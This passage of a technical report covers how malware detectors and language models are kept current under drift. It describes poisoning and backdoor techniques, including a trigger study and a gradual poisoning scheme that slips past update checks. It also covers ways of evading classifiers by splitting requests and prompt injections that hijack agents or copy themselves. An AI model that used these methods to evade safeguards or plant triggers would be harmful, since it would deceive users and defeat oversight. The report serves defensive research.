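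The table gives the results with 400 labels a month. 400 apps chosen at random would include 11.7% of the errors. The second-to-last column shows how much F1 changes on the remaining apps when the detector declines to classify its least certain cases. The last column shows how much F1 changes per month when it classifies every app.

| Classifier and score | F1 | Excess error | Errors among the 400 most uncertain | Effect of declining cases | Monthly trend |
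|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5 | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | −0.93 |
| RAMDA | 41.5 | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | −0.89 |
| HCC, model confidence | 39.1 | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | −1.04 |
| HCC, contrastive score | 39.1 | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | −1.04 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5 | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | −1.23 |
| CADE, model confidence | 38.3 | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | −0.81 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3 | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | −0.81 |
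| TIF | 38.3 | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | −1.20 |
| Random forest | 37.8 | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | −0.82 |
| DREBIN | 30.4 | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | −1.32 |
| MalCertain | 29.7 | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | −1.33 |
| SecSVM | 26.8 | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | −1.61 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, five calibration sets | 38.4 | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | −1.33 |
| Transcendent on DeepDrebin, one set | 37.7 | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | −1.23 |
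| Transcendent on DREBIN, five sets | 32.2 | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | −1.33 |
| Transcendent on DREBIN, one set | 31.5 | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | −1.34 |

DRMD, which uses reinforcement learning, had the highest F1. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, had the most reliable ranking. Every method placed less than a third of a month's errors among the 400 most uncertain apps, so most errors would never have reached an analyst.

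Results were similar with smaller budgets. The method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable ranking, and every method's F1 declined over the 30 months. Each doubling of the budget raised the best F1 by three or four points, but the comparison with 400 labels is approximate because those results come from a separate set of runs.

| Labels a month | Highest F1 | Lowest excess error | Most errors among the labelled number of uncertain apps | Same share if chosen at random |
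|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.1 | 4.95 | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 36.0 | 4.85 | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 40.2 | 4.69 | 19.2% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 43.5 | 4.53 | 30.6% | 11.7% |

Some methods were wrong most often on the predictions that should have been most reliable. Among the 1% of apps that CADE's distance score ranked as most familiar, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. Malware that resembles benign apps would produce this pattern, because it lies close to the benign class. For both HCC and CADE, the specialised score also ranked errors less well than the same model's plain confidence. The benchmark's version of HCC trained without family labels and used plain confidence to choose which apps to label, so its result does not test the original design.

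Uncertainty rankings can also get worse with time. In the first six months, HCC's contrastive score ranked a randomly chosen error as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct prediction 62% of the time. In the last six months, this fell to 48%, slightly worse than chance. F1 doesn't show this kind of decline. On AndroZoo data with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose while its score on the same ranking measure fell from 76% to 46%.

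Setting aside the least certain apps lowered F1 on the rest in nine of the 16 results. This happens when a detector flags malware correctly but with low confidence, because setting those apps aside removes correct detections. F1 rose by six or seven points, however, for all four Transcendent configurations. These figures leave out what analysts would find in the apps set aside, so a lower F1 doesn't mean that the whole process catches less malware. The workload was also hard to control, and CADE's model confidence set aside 23.6% of apps when the target was 11.7%.

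The results vary by dataset. F1 stayed almost flat on APIGraph but mostly rose on AndroZoo. On APIGraph and the Transcendent dataset, the method with the highest F1 often also had the best ranking. Hypercube avoids more of the sampling problems that Chow and colleagues identified, so its results deserve more weight, but they cover only Android apps. Herzog and colleagues did not test CITADEL.

### Dividing the labelling budget

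A team needs to label both uncertain and random files. Random files let it measure its errors well, including errors outside the uncertain files that it could not otherwise count. But a model learns slowly from random files alone, as CITADEL's results with random labels show.

The company's monitoring plan already includes a random sample of 300 unflagged files a month. Suppose its analysts can check 300 more each month, and they choose the unflagged files that the detector is least sure about. After three months, they find 10 malicious files in the random sample of 900 and 90 among the 900 uncertain files. Uncertain files are nine times as likely to be missed malware, so they are the better source of training examples. But the random sample was drawn from about 27,000 unflagged files, which suggests that the detector missed about 300 malicious files. The 90 found among the uncertain files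 are only about 30% of that total.

With only 10 files found at random, the true share could be between about 16% and 63%. A year of labels at the same rates would narrow the range to between 22% and 42%. The company can compare several confidence scores on the same labelled files, starting with the model's plain confidence, and switch if another score finds more of the errors. It should repeat the comparison after every retraining, since a new model may assign high confidence to different mistakes.

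The malicious files in the random sample that the detector confidently classified as benign are worth examining. If several belong to one family, the analysts can search for more of its files and label those next, even though the detector classifies them as benign with high confidence.

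## Updating a model without forgetting, lost robustness or poisoned data

Once analysts have labelled a month's files, the team has to train the detector on them without weakening it. The new version might miss old malware that the previous one caught, lose its resistance to attacks, or learn from files that an attacker planted.

### Ways to build the new version

Training afresh means discarding the old model and training a new one on all the labelled files, old and new. It is usually the slowest method, and the new files can have little effect on the model when the old ones far outnumber them. If the company has 100,000 old labelled files and 300 new ones, the new ones make up only 0.3% of the training data.

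Fine-tuning continues training the existing model on the new files alone, which is quick but can erase what the model learned earlier. Replay reduces that risk by mixing stored old files with the new ones. Domain adaptation trains on both sets and pushes the model to represent old and new files similarly, so that what it learned from the many old labels carries over to the new files.

The choice also determines how easily a team can undo a mistake. If analysts discover 50 wrongly labelled files, retraining from scratch without them removes their influence. Deleting the files doesn't repair a fine-tuned model, because they have already changed its weights. The team has to go back to a version trained before the files were added and repeat every later update without them.

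### Forgetting old malware

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. Under the earlier formula, 5 + 20 × packed + 6 × calls, a packed malware file with one call scores 31, just above the alarm threshold of 30. Suppose that for several months most packed files are ordinary software, and fine-tuning on only those months' data cuts the weight of packing from 20 to 8. If the old malware returns, the same file scores 19 and raises no alarm. A real detector has other features that could separate this malware from ordinary packed software, but the model learns to use them only if the old files are still in the training data.

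*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) points out that malware families persist, reuse code and reappear, so new variants often share structure with old ones. A model that forgets old malware also helps attackers, who can resubmit old files with almost no effort.

SEED is a method for updating a detector when most files have no label. It combines replay with two other techniques:

- For each unlabelled file, it finds a very similar labelled file in the network's internal representation and trains the network to give both the same answer. If no labelled file is close enough, it skips the unlabelled one.
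- It restricts changes to the weights so that they interfere less with what the network learned about earlier malware. If an old family's score depends on the sum of two weights, for example, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves that score unchanged.

Amalapuram and colleagues gave SEED labels for only a fifth of the files in an initial period, then 100 new labels a month. They compared it with HCC, the method of Chen, Ding and Wagner, which normally needs labels for every file in the initial period. The table shows the AUT for malware in the later months, calculated from the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over every alarm threshold. Random scores would give about 0.43 on BODMAS, a set of Windows files, and 0.10 on the two Android datasets.

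| Dataset | HCC, all initial files labelled | HCC, a fifth labelled | SEED, a fifth labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |
| APIGraph | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.930 |

With few initial labels, SEED did much better than HCC on BODMAS and AndroZoo but slightly worse on APIGraph, whose features already group related malware together. SEED still detected malware from the initial period about as well as the fully labelled HCC did. On AndroZoo, its AUT for that malware was 0.878, compared with 0.877 for HCC. Raising the budget from 50 to 250 labels a month increased SEED's AUT on later malware only from 0.793 to 0.810 on BODMAS and from 0.839 to 0.878 on AndroZoo.

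More labels would still help on the Android data. A-GEM, an older method that uses stored examples to correct each weight update, reached 0.938 on AndroZoo and 0.965 on APIGraph when every training file had a label. Labeling every file would be too expensive in practice, but these scores show how much improvement is still possible.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Amalapuram and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, and SEED's advantage over HCC on BODMAS just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). HCC's results on AndroZoo with a fifth of the labels are identical at 100 and 200 labels a month, so one set may be a copying error. The test files are a random quarter of each month's files, so a detector updated with that month's labels has already trained on files from the same month. SEED also kept all the labelled files from the initial period,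 so these results don't show how few old files a team could safely store.

A team can check for forgetting by keeping a few dozen files from each old malware family out of training and testing every new version on them. The overall detection rate may barely change when a model forgets one family. If a family makes up 2% of the malware and the new version misses all of it, the overall rate falls by at most two percentage points.

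### Adapting with few new labels

Li and colleagues report that neither training afresh nor ordinary fine-tuning works well when new labels are scarce. The detector they studied, AdvDA, uses domain adaptation. It has three parts. A generator turns each file into a list of 512 numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to decide whether the file is malicious, and a discriminator tries to tell from the same numbers whether the file is old or new. Training minimises

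loss on old files + λ₁ × loss on new files + λ₂ × separability

The loss on old files measures how badly the classifier does on the large, older labelled set. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and at 50% it is 0.69. The second term measures the same thing on the few new labelled files. Its weight, λ₁, was 0.5 in the study.

Separability measures how well the best discriminator can tell old files from new ones. It is minus the sum of the discriminator's average losses on the two groups. If the discriminator is always right and certain, both losses are zero and so is the separability. If it can only guess, each loss is 0.69 and the separability is −1.39. Training minimises the total, so the generator learns to make old and new files hard to tell apart. Training alternates between the discriminator, which learns to separate the two groups,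 and the rest of the network.

The weight λ₂ was only 0.02, so this term has a small effect. With a loss of 0.10 on old files and 0.30 on new ones, the total is 0.25 if the discriminator is always right and 0.222 if it can only guess. Too large a weight could do harm because some differences between old and new files are real. For instance, if malware has become much rarer, forcing the two groups to look alike could push some benign files towards the malicious ones.

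### Keeping an adapted detector robust

This objective does not account for an attacker, and AdvDA was vulnerable to both the white-box attack and MalGuise, which alters the program itself. Li and colleagues then tried to fix this with adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data.

One study simulated monthly updates to a malware detector, using Windows malware from 2024. Each update used files from March to May plus 500 randomly chosen labelled files from one later month, and the updated detector was tested on the month after that. With fewer than 500 newer files, the detector needed such a high threshold to avoid false alarms that it flagged almost nothing. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the month before.

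AdvDA reads each file as an image, and the white-box attack may change every pixel slightly. The table shows results for two limits on that change, 2 and 8 steps on a scale of 255. All the versions in the table that were trained on white-box attacks used only the smaller limit in training. The results are averages over five monthly updates and three false-alarm settings between 0.5% and 2%.

| Attacked inputs used in training | Small white-box attack succeeds | Large white-box attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware detected | Hours per update |
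|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| White-box, new files only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| White-box, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

The training gave no protection against the other attack and barely helped against a stronger version of the same one. Training on the stronger version's larger pixel changes cut its success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

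The version in the last row resists MalGuise best but would be the worst one to use. It detects 313 of 1,000 malicious files, and MalGuise would get about 10 of those through, leaving 303. The version trained on attacked new files alone detects 700 and would lose about 36, leaving 664. The undefended detector would still detect about 612 after the attack. These totals are rough because Li and colleagues measured attacks only on malware that all the versions detected, but the differences are large. The last version also takes 77 times as long as the undefended one, mostly because the team has to run MalGuise on all the old malware first.

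MalGuise's low success rate against the undefended detector doesn't carry over to every model. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues think the rate was low because AdvDA's image network smooths over small local changes to a program. They had no dates for the benign files and assumed that benign software doesn't change, which breaks one of the rules for a time-ordered test and probably inflates the detection rates.

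Li and colleagues suggest running two detectors, one trained against each attack, and flagging a file if either detects it. An attacker would have to fool both. But if each detector wrongly flags 1% of benign files, the two together could wrongly flag up to 2%, or 180 of the company's 9,000 benign files a month instead of 90. They haven't tested this arrangement.

Each monthly version in the study got its own adversarial training, so the results don't show whether a protected detector would stay protected after an ordinary update on unaltered files. A team that skips this training one month has to rerun the attacks before assuming that last month's protection still holds.

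### Preparing for change in advance

Hospitals often can't update a model every month, because experts have to label the outcomes, and privacy rules and regulators restrict what they may do with the data. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, propose a method called ADAPT that tries to make a model last longer. "Adversarial" here refers to planning for the worst case and doesn't involve attackers. ADAPT has three steps:

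1. Fit a separate simple model to each past year and to the current year. Each model is a list of weights, one per feature.
2. Treat weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures. Discard mixtures that predict poorly on current patients whose records were held back from training.
3. Choose the model whose error is smallest in the worst of the remaining futures.

Suppose one candidate model has an error of 10% in one possible future and 20% in another, while a second has errors of 13% and 15%. The method selects the second because its worst error is lower. It uses only the weights from past years, not the patients' records, and an approximation allows the final model to be found in a single calculation.

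Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on psychiatric patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, using records from 2005 to 2021. The models predicted suicide attempts within a year from 103 medical features, plus age, gender and race. During that period, American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes, and the COVID-19 pandemic began. To validate the Boston models externally, the researchers ran them on patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina.

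The table gives each method's AUC for separating patients who attempted suicide from those who didn't. The 2020 columns give the average AUC of models built for earlier years and not retrained since.

| Method | Boston, same year | Boston, 2020, older models | Duke, same year | Duke, 2020, older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.818 | 0.771 |
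| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.758 |

Xiong and colleagues measured ageing by comparing old models with fresh ones built for the year being predicted. They divided the loss of AUC by the difference between the fresh model's AUC and 0.5, the score for guessing. If a fresh model scores 0.85 and an old one 0.82, the loss is 0.03 / 0.35, or 8.6%. In Boston, ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, while the pooled model lost 5.1% and 12.1%. Maximin, a more cautious method that keeps mixtures even if they fit current patients badly, lost only 5.2% after eight years. But its AUC was much lower to begin with, so slow ageing alone isn't a good reason to choose a model.

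These results are encouraging, especially because the advantage held at a second hospital system. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model could keep its AUC while its risk estimates became too high or too low. ADAPT also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would call for other measures. The assumption suits malware detection even less, because attackers look for changes that past models did not cover.

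### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new inputs while it is in use, without labels. One common technique recalculates the averages that a network uses to standardise its inputs. Suppose a feature of camera images normally averages 2, and a new camera adds 1 to every value. The system calculates the new average, 3, from recent images and subtracts that instead of 2, which cancels the camera's effect. Other techniques adjust the weights to make the model's predictions on the new inputs more confident or more consistent.

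The system cannot verify that the inputs it adapts to are genuine. If it processes 200 images at a time and an attacker supplies 40 of them with a value of 8, while the others still average 2, the overall average rises to 3.2. Another customer's image with a value of 3 should count as above average but now counts as below, even though the attacker never altered it. According to *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), earlier experiments found that a few poisoned inputs can substantially degrade such systems.

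Earlier targeted attacks tended to make a model give one answer suspiciously often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that is harder to notice. It changes the model's answer only for images that carry a chosen mark, such as a small patch. On three standard collections of damaged images, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 90% of the marked images, while its overall mix of predictions stayed close to normal. A monitor that tracks how often the model gives each answer would therefore probably miss the attack.

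The attack works only under demanding conditions. The attacker needs a copy of the original model, but not the adaptation method or other customers' data. The attacker's images must be in the same batch as the marked one, and the mark must appear in the victim's image, for example as a sticker on an object that a camera records. Restoring the approved model after every batch would keep damage from building up, but it wouldn't stop this attack, which works within a single batch. Adapting the model separately for each customer would stop it, but a customer with few inputs would get unreliable averages.

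Language models can also train during use. In one method, a model answers the same question several times and gets a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that slipping jailbreak prompts into the stream of questions made an already safe model safer and a vulnerable one more harmful. This happens because training reinforces whichever response is most common, so if five of eight answers comply with a harmful request, it rewards compliance. An attacker could also make a fairly safe model more harmful by combining harmful and harmless questions in one prompt.

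### How bad data gets into an update

A malware detector that labels its own training data, as DroidEvolver did, can poison that data with its own errors. If it misses 100 of 1,000 malicious files, those 100 enter the next training set labeled as benign, and the new version learns to classify similar malware as benign.

Amalapuram and colleagues measured the damage by letting the detector, instead of analysts, label the new files. In the results below, the detector started with labels for 40% of the files in the initial period.

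| Dataset | AUT with analysts' labels | AUT with the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| APIGraph | 0.931 | 0.658 |
| AndroZoo | 0.832 | 0.362 |

BODMAS covers little more than a year, which may be why self-labelling did so little damage there.

An attacker can also poison a model gradually. Suppose the team rejects any update that lowers the average score of known malware by more than 2 points from the previous version. The attacker supplies harmless files that look a little more like malware every month. Analysts correctly label them benign, and each monthly update lowers the malware scores by 1.5 points. Every update passes, but after a year the scores have fallen by 18 points, and a malicious file that used to score 45 now scores 27 and gets through. Comparing each new version with a fixed one from a year ago, as well as with last month's, would reveal the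 decline.

Another kind of poisoned data has little effect until someone adds clean data to it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. This produced 5,000 examples with numbers but no German words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples, and it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same examples plus 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

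Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned examples alone for just as many steps still produced no German. The effect also appeared in very different settings:

| Setting | Unwanted behaviour with poison alone | After adding clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old-fashioned bird names, answers like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
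| Examples of cheating on tasks, harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Marked and mislabelled digits, other marked digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

All these figures are for inputs that contain the trigger, which was the name Michael, a particular instruction or a white patch. Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always appear together, so training can link the unwanted behaviour to either. Linking it to the task, continuing number lists, takes a smaller change to the model, and that link has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only remaining explanation. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

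L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%. The experiments followed this pattern, and the model never answered in German when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

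Apart from the small digit classifier, the work covers only two small language models and poison that the researchers made themselves. It also doesn't explain why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without clean data. Replay could help an attacker's poison work, because old files of the same kind as the new ones, but without the attacker's trigger, are the sort of clean data that made the poison work in this study. Clarke and colleagues didn't test replay, so whether it has this effect in a malware detector is unknown.

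### Protecting the update

A team can start by recording each training file's provenance, including where it came from, when it arrived, who or what labelled it, and which model versions trained on it. If a source turns out to be hostile, the team can find its files, return to a model version from before they arrived, and retrain without them. But records don't prevent poisoning, and an honest source can unknowingly pass on poisoned files.

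Quarantine holds new files back until their labels have settled. Amalapuram and colleagues tested this on APIGraph by reversing some of the labels. With 40% of them wrong, SEED's AUT fell to 0.46. When the researchers retrained it with correct labels a month later, the AUT was 0.89. The drawback is that the detector goes without the newest files while it waits. With 80% of the labels wrong at first, correcting them after one month gave an AUT of 0.88, but correcting them after 11 months gave only 0.81. In the experiment, all labels were correct once the wait was over, even after a month, whereas antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Quarantine also doesn't stop poisoned files whose labels are correct, and a patient attacker can wait for the quarantine to end.

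Limits per source keep any one supplier from dominating an update. They should be absolute numbers, because a percentage allows more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. In the German experiment, the attacker needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, so a limit of 1% per source would have allowed twice that number. Clarke and colleagues also cite a study in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data. Even an absolute limit fails if the attacker can submit data under many identities, and a strict one may shut out a large honest supplier that sees new malware first.

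Trusted reference data is a set of files that experts have checked and that outsiders can't add to. Running each new version of the model on it can reveal forgetting, self-poisoning and gradual decline. The set needs regular additions, because a detector can do well on old reference files while failing on current ones. Keeping the original files unchanged lets the team compare versions over several years. Reference files are unlikely to contain a backdoor's secret trigger, so a model with a backdoor may still pass.

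Because poison can depend on the data around it, the team has to test a model trained on the complete mixture as well as inspect each new batch. It can list the features that occur in only one source, such as a name, a template or an unusual packing tool, then add each one to reference files and see whether the answers change. Even an inexact match can have an effect. In the cheating experiment, an instruction that resembled the trigger produced harmful answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this. Both measures work only for features that somebody has noticed, and removing a feature could also discard a real sign of malware.

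## Retraining language models and agents on newly found attacks

Every attack that works on a language model can also become training data for the next version. According to Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, new jailbreaks often appear within days of a guardrail update, so developers go through the same steps again and again:

1. Find attacks that work. They come from people paid to attack the system, automated attackers, outside researchers and live traffic.
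2. Group the attacks by technique, meaning the way the text gets the model to change course, whatever its wording.
3. Generate variants of each attack, usually with another language model, so that the training data covers more than a few exact wordings.
4. Retrain the model, its guardrail or both. A simple rule can block the attack in the meantime.
5. Test the new version on attacks that were not in the training data and on harmless requests.

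Attacks from live traffic need the same checks as any other outside data, because someone may have planted them.

Grouping attacks by technique affects testing as well as training. Suppose a company with an email agent finds 1,000 working prompt injections, of which 900 share one technique and 100 use others. It holds back a random tenth for testing. If the retrained agent resists only the common technique, it will still pass about 90% of the test. Holding back whole techniques would expose this weakness, just as a time-ordered test exposes a detector that only recognises old malware families.

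The retraining data has to include harmless requests that look like attacks. Ordinary email is full of instructions, such as a colleague's request to send a report by Friday, and an agent that stops working whenever it reads one is useless. An agent should ignore a prompt injection and finish the user's task, whereas a chatbot can refuse a jailbreak.

### Responding to a new jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) studied how well developers can block jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A language model wrote variants of each example, and the researchers fine-tuned a guard model on them. The average attack success rate fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with the largest number of variants. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped.

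Retraining shortens the time an attack works but can't stop its first uses, because the developer needs an example of the attack to start from. If people use a jailbreak 100 times a day, blocking it after two days instead of 30 cuts its total uses from 3,000 to 200.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers depend less on examples of attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) start with a constitution, a written description of the content a model may and may not produce. A language model uses it to generate many training examples for two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the constitution and generate new data. The original system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

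Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked this design again in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only next to the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. In a test of two of them, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

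Anthropic responded mainly by using an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. The existing input classifier could do this without any special training. It took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a lighter classifier in front of it, which passed on only about 10% of traffic. The lighter classifier still ran on all traffic and accounted for 77% of the new system's compute.

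The final version replaces it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The cost is relative to the system with separate classifiers.

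| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are clearer than the gain in security. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but there would be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The comparison is also limited because the systems guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed between tests.

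The refusal rates in the table include refusals of genuine attacks, so the share of requests wrongly refused is lower. At a rate of 0.05%, the final system would refuse 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 for the original. The 0.05% rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them.

No participant in the paid testing programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme, after much effort and with automated tools, found such jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence. The final system's good result in the same kind of testing therefore doesn't show that it would stop such attacks.

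### How OpenAI and Google harden their agents

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a retraining cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. Before settling on an injection, the attacker tests it in a simulator and receives a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again.

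This attacker found techniques that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks that had worked against the old one, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all users.

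OpenAI has since built a stronger attacking model, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer guide improvement. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 and did not release the attacking model.

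In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread like a computer worm. Agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, though only in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI plans to train future models against these attacks.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model. They show 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones, which reach the agent through outside material, or about one failure in 10,000 direct attacks and 29 in 1,000 indirect ones. These figures alone don't show how the model would do against an attacker who keeps revising a failed injection.

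*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the most effective injections now resemble the deception con artists use on people. Filters that inspect incoming text usually miss them, because recognising a lie often takes context that the filter lacks. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. OpenAI therefore supplements training with a check on what the agent is about to send. If information from a conversation would go to a third party, the system asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

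In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes a similar cycle for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software. In this cycle, staff reproduce every newly found attack, check it for duplicates and file it by technique and impact. Google then generates variants, retrains its classifiers and the Gemini model, and rewrites the instructions that guide its other defences. Some fixes, such as a rule about which tools the agent may use in sequence, need only a change of settings, so they can take effect before any retraining. Finally, Google simulates attacks on its applications with the improved defence switched on and off.

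Google tests the retrained classifiers on variants it kept out of the training data. If variants of the same attack are in both the training and test sets, this test has the same weakness as the random split described above. Gavish doesn't say whether Google holds out whole techniques.

Neither Gavish nor OpenAI's account of Atlas gives attack success rates. The best evidence on this approach comes from Kurakin and colleagues. Their adaptive swarm succeeded against Gemini far more often than attacks reused from an earlier human competition. One would expect this gap if retraining fixes known vulnerabilities faster than it prevents new ones, but the swarm also had many more attempts.

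### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack tool with the most successes provides the best training data. It used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

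The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then attacked it on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo. They used three attack methods not used in the training and counted the result of the most successful one. The injection succeeded in 19 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 11 against the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

The researchers also tested a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second retraining method, reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning teaches the model to copy recorded correct actions. Reinforcement learning lets the model act for itself and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the attacker hijacked. The last column is for a collection gathered by their own tool, PIPETTE.

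| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Fine-tuning gave better protection than reinforcement learning but reduced performance on harmless tasks more. Llama-3.1-8B originally completed 40% of 97 harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on PISmith's or RL-Hammer's attacks, it completed about 16%. After reinforcement learning on those attacks, it completed 26% and 30%, respectively.

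He et al. think PISmith's collection contained many rewordings of a few attack techniques. An attacking model earns the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one, so it tends to repeat whatever works. PISmith and RL-Hammer both try to encourage variety, but they measure it by the wording. RL-Hammer's attacker could score well on that measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. PISmith reduces the pressure for variety once attacks start to succeed.

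PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm looks for 32 basic techniques that, in combination, account for these descriptions.
3. Another language model grades how fully the known techniques explain each new successful injection, from 0 to 1.
4. The attacker earns a bonus of 1 minus that grade. An injection that the known techniques explain at 0.9 earns 0.1, while one they explain at 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed injections earn no bonus.
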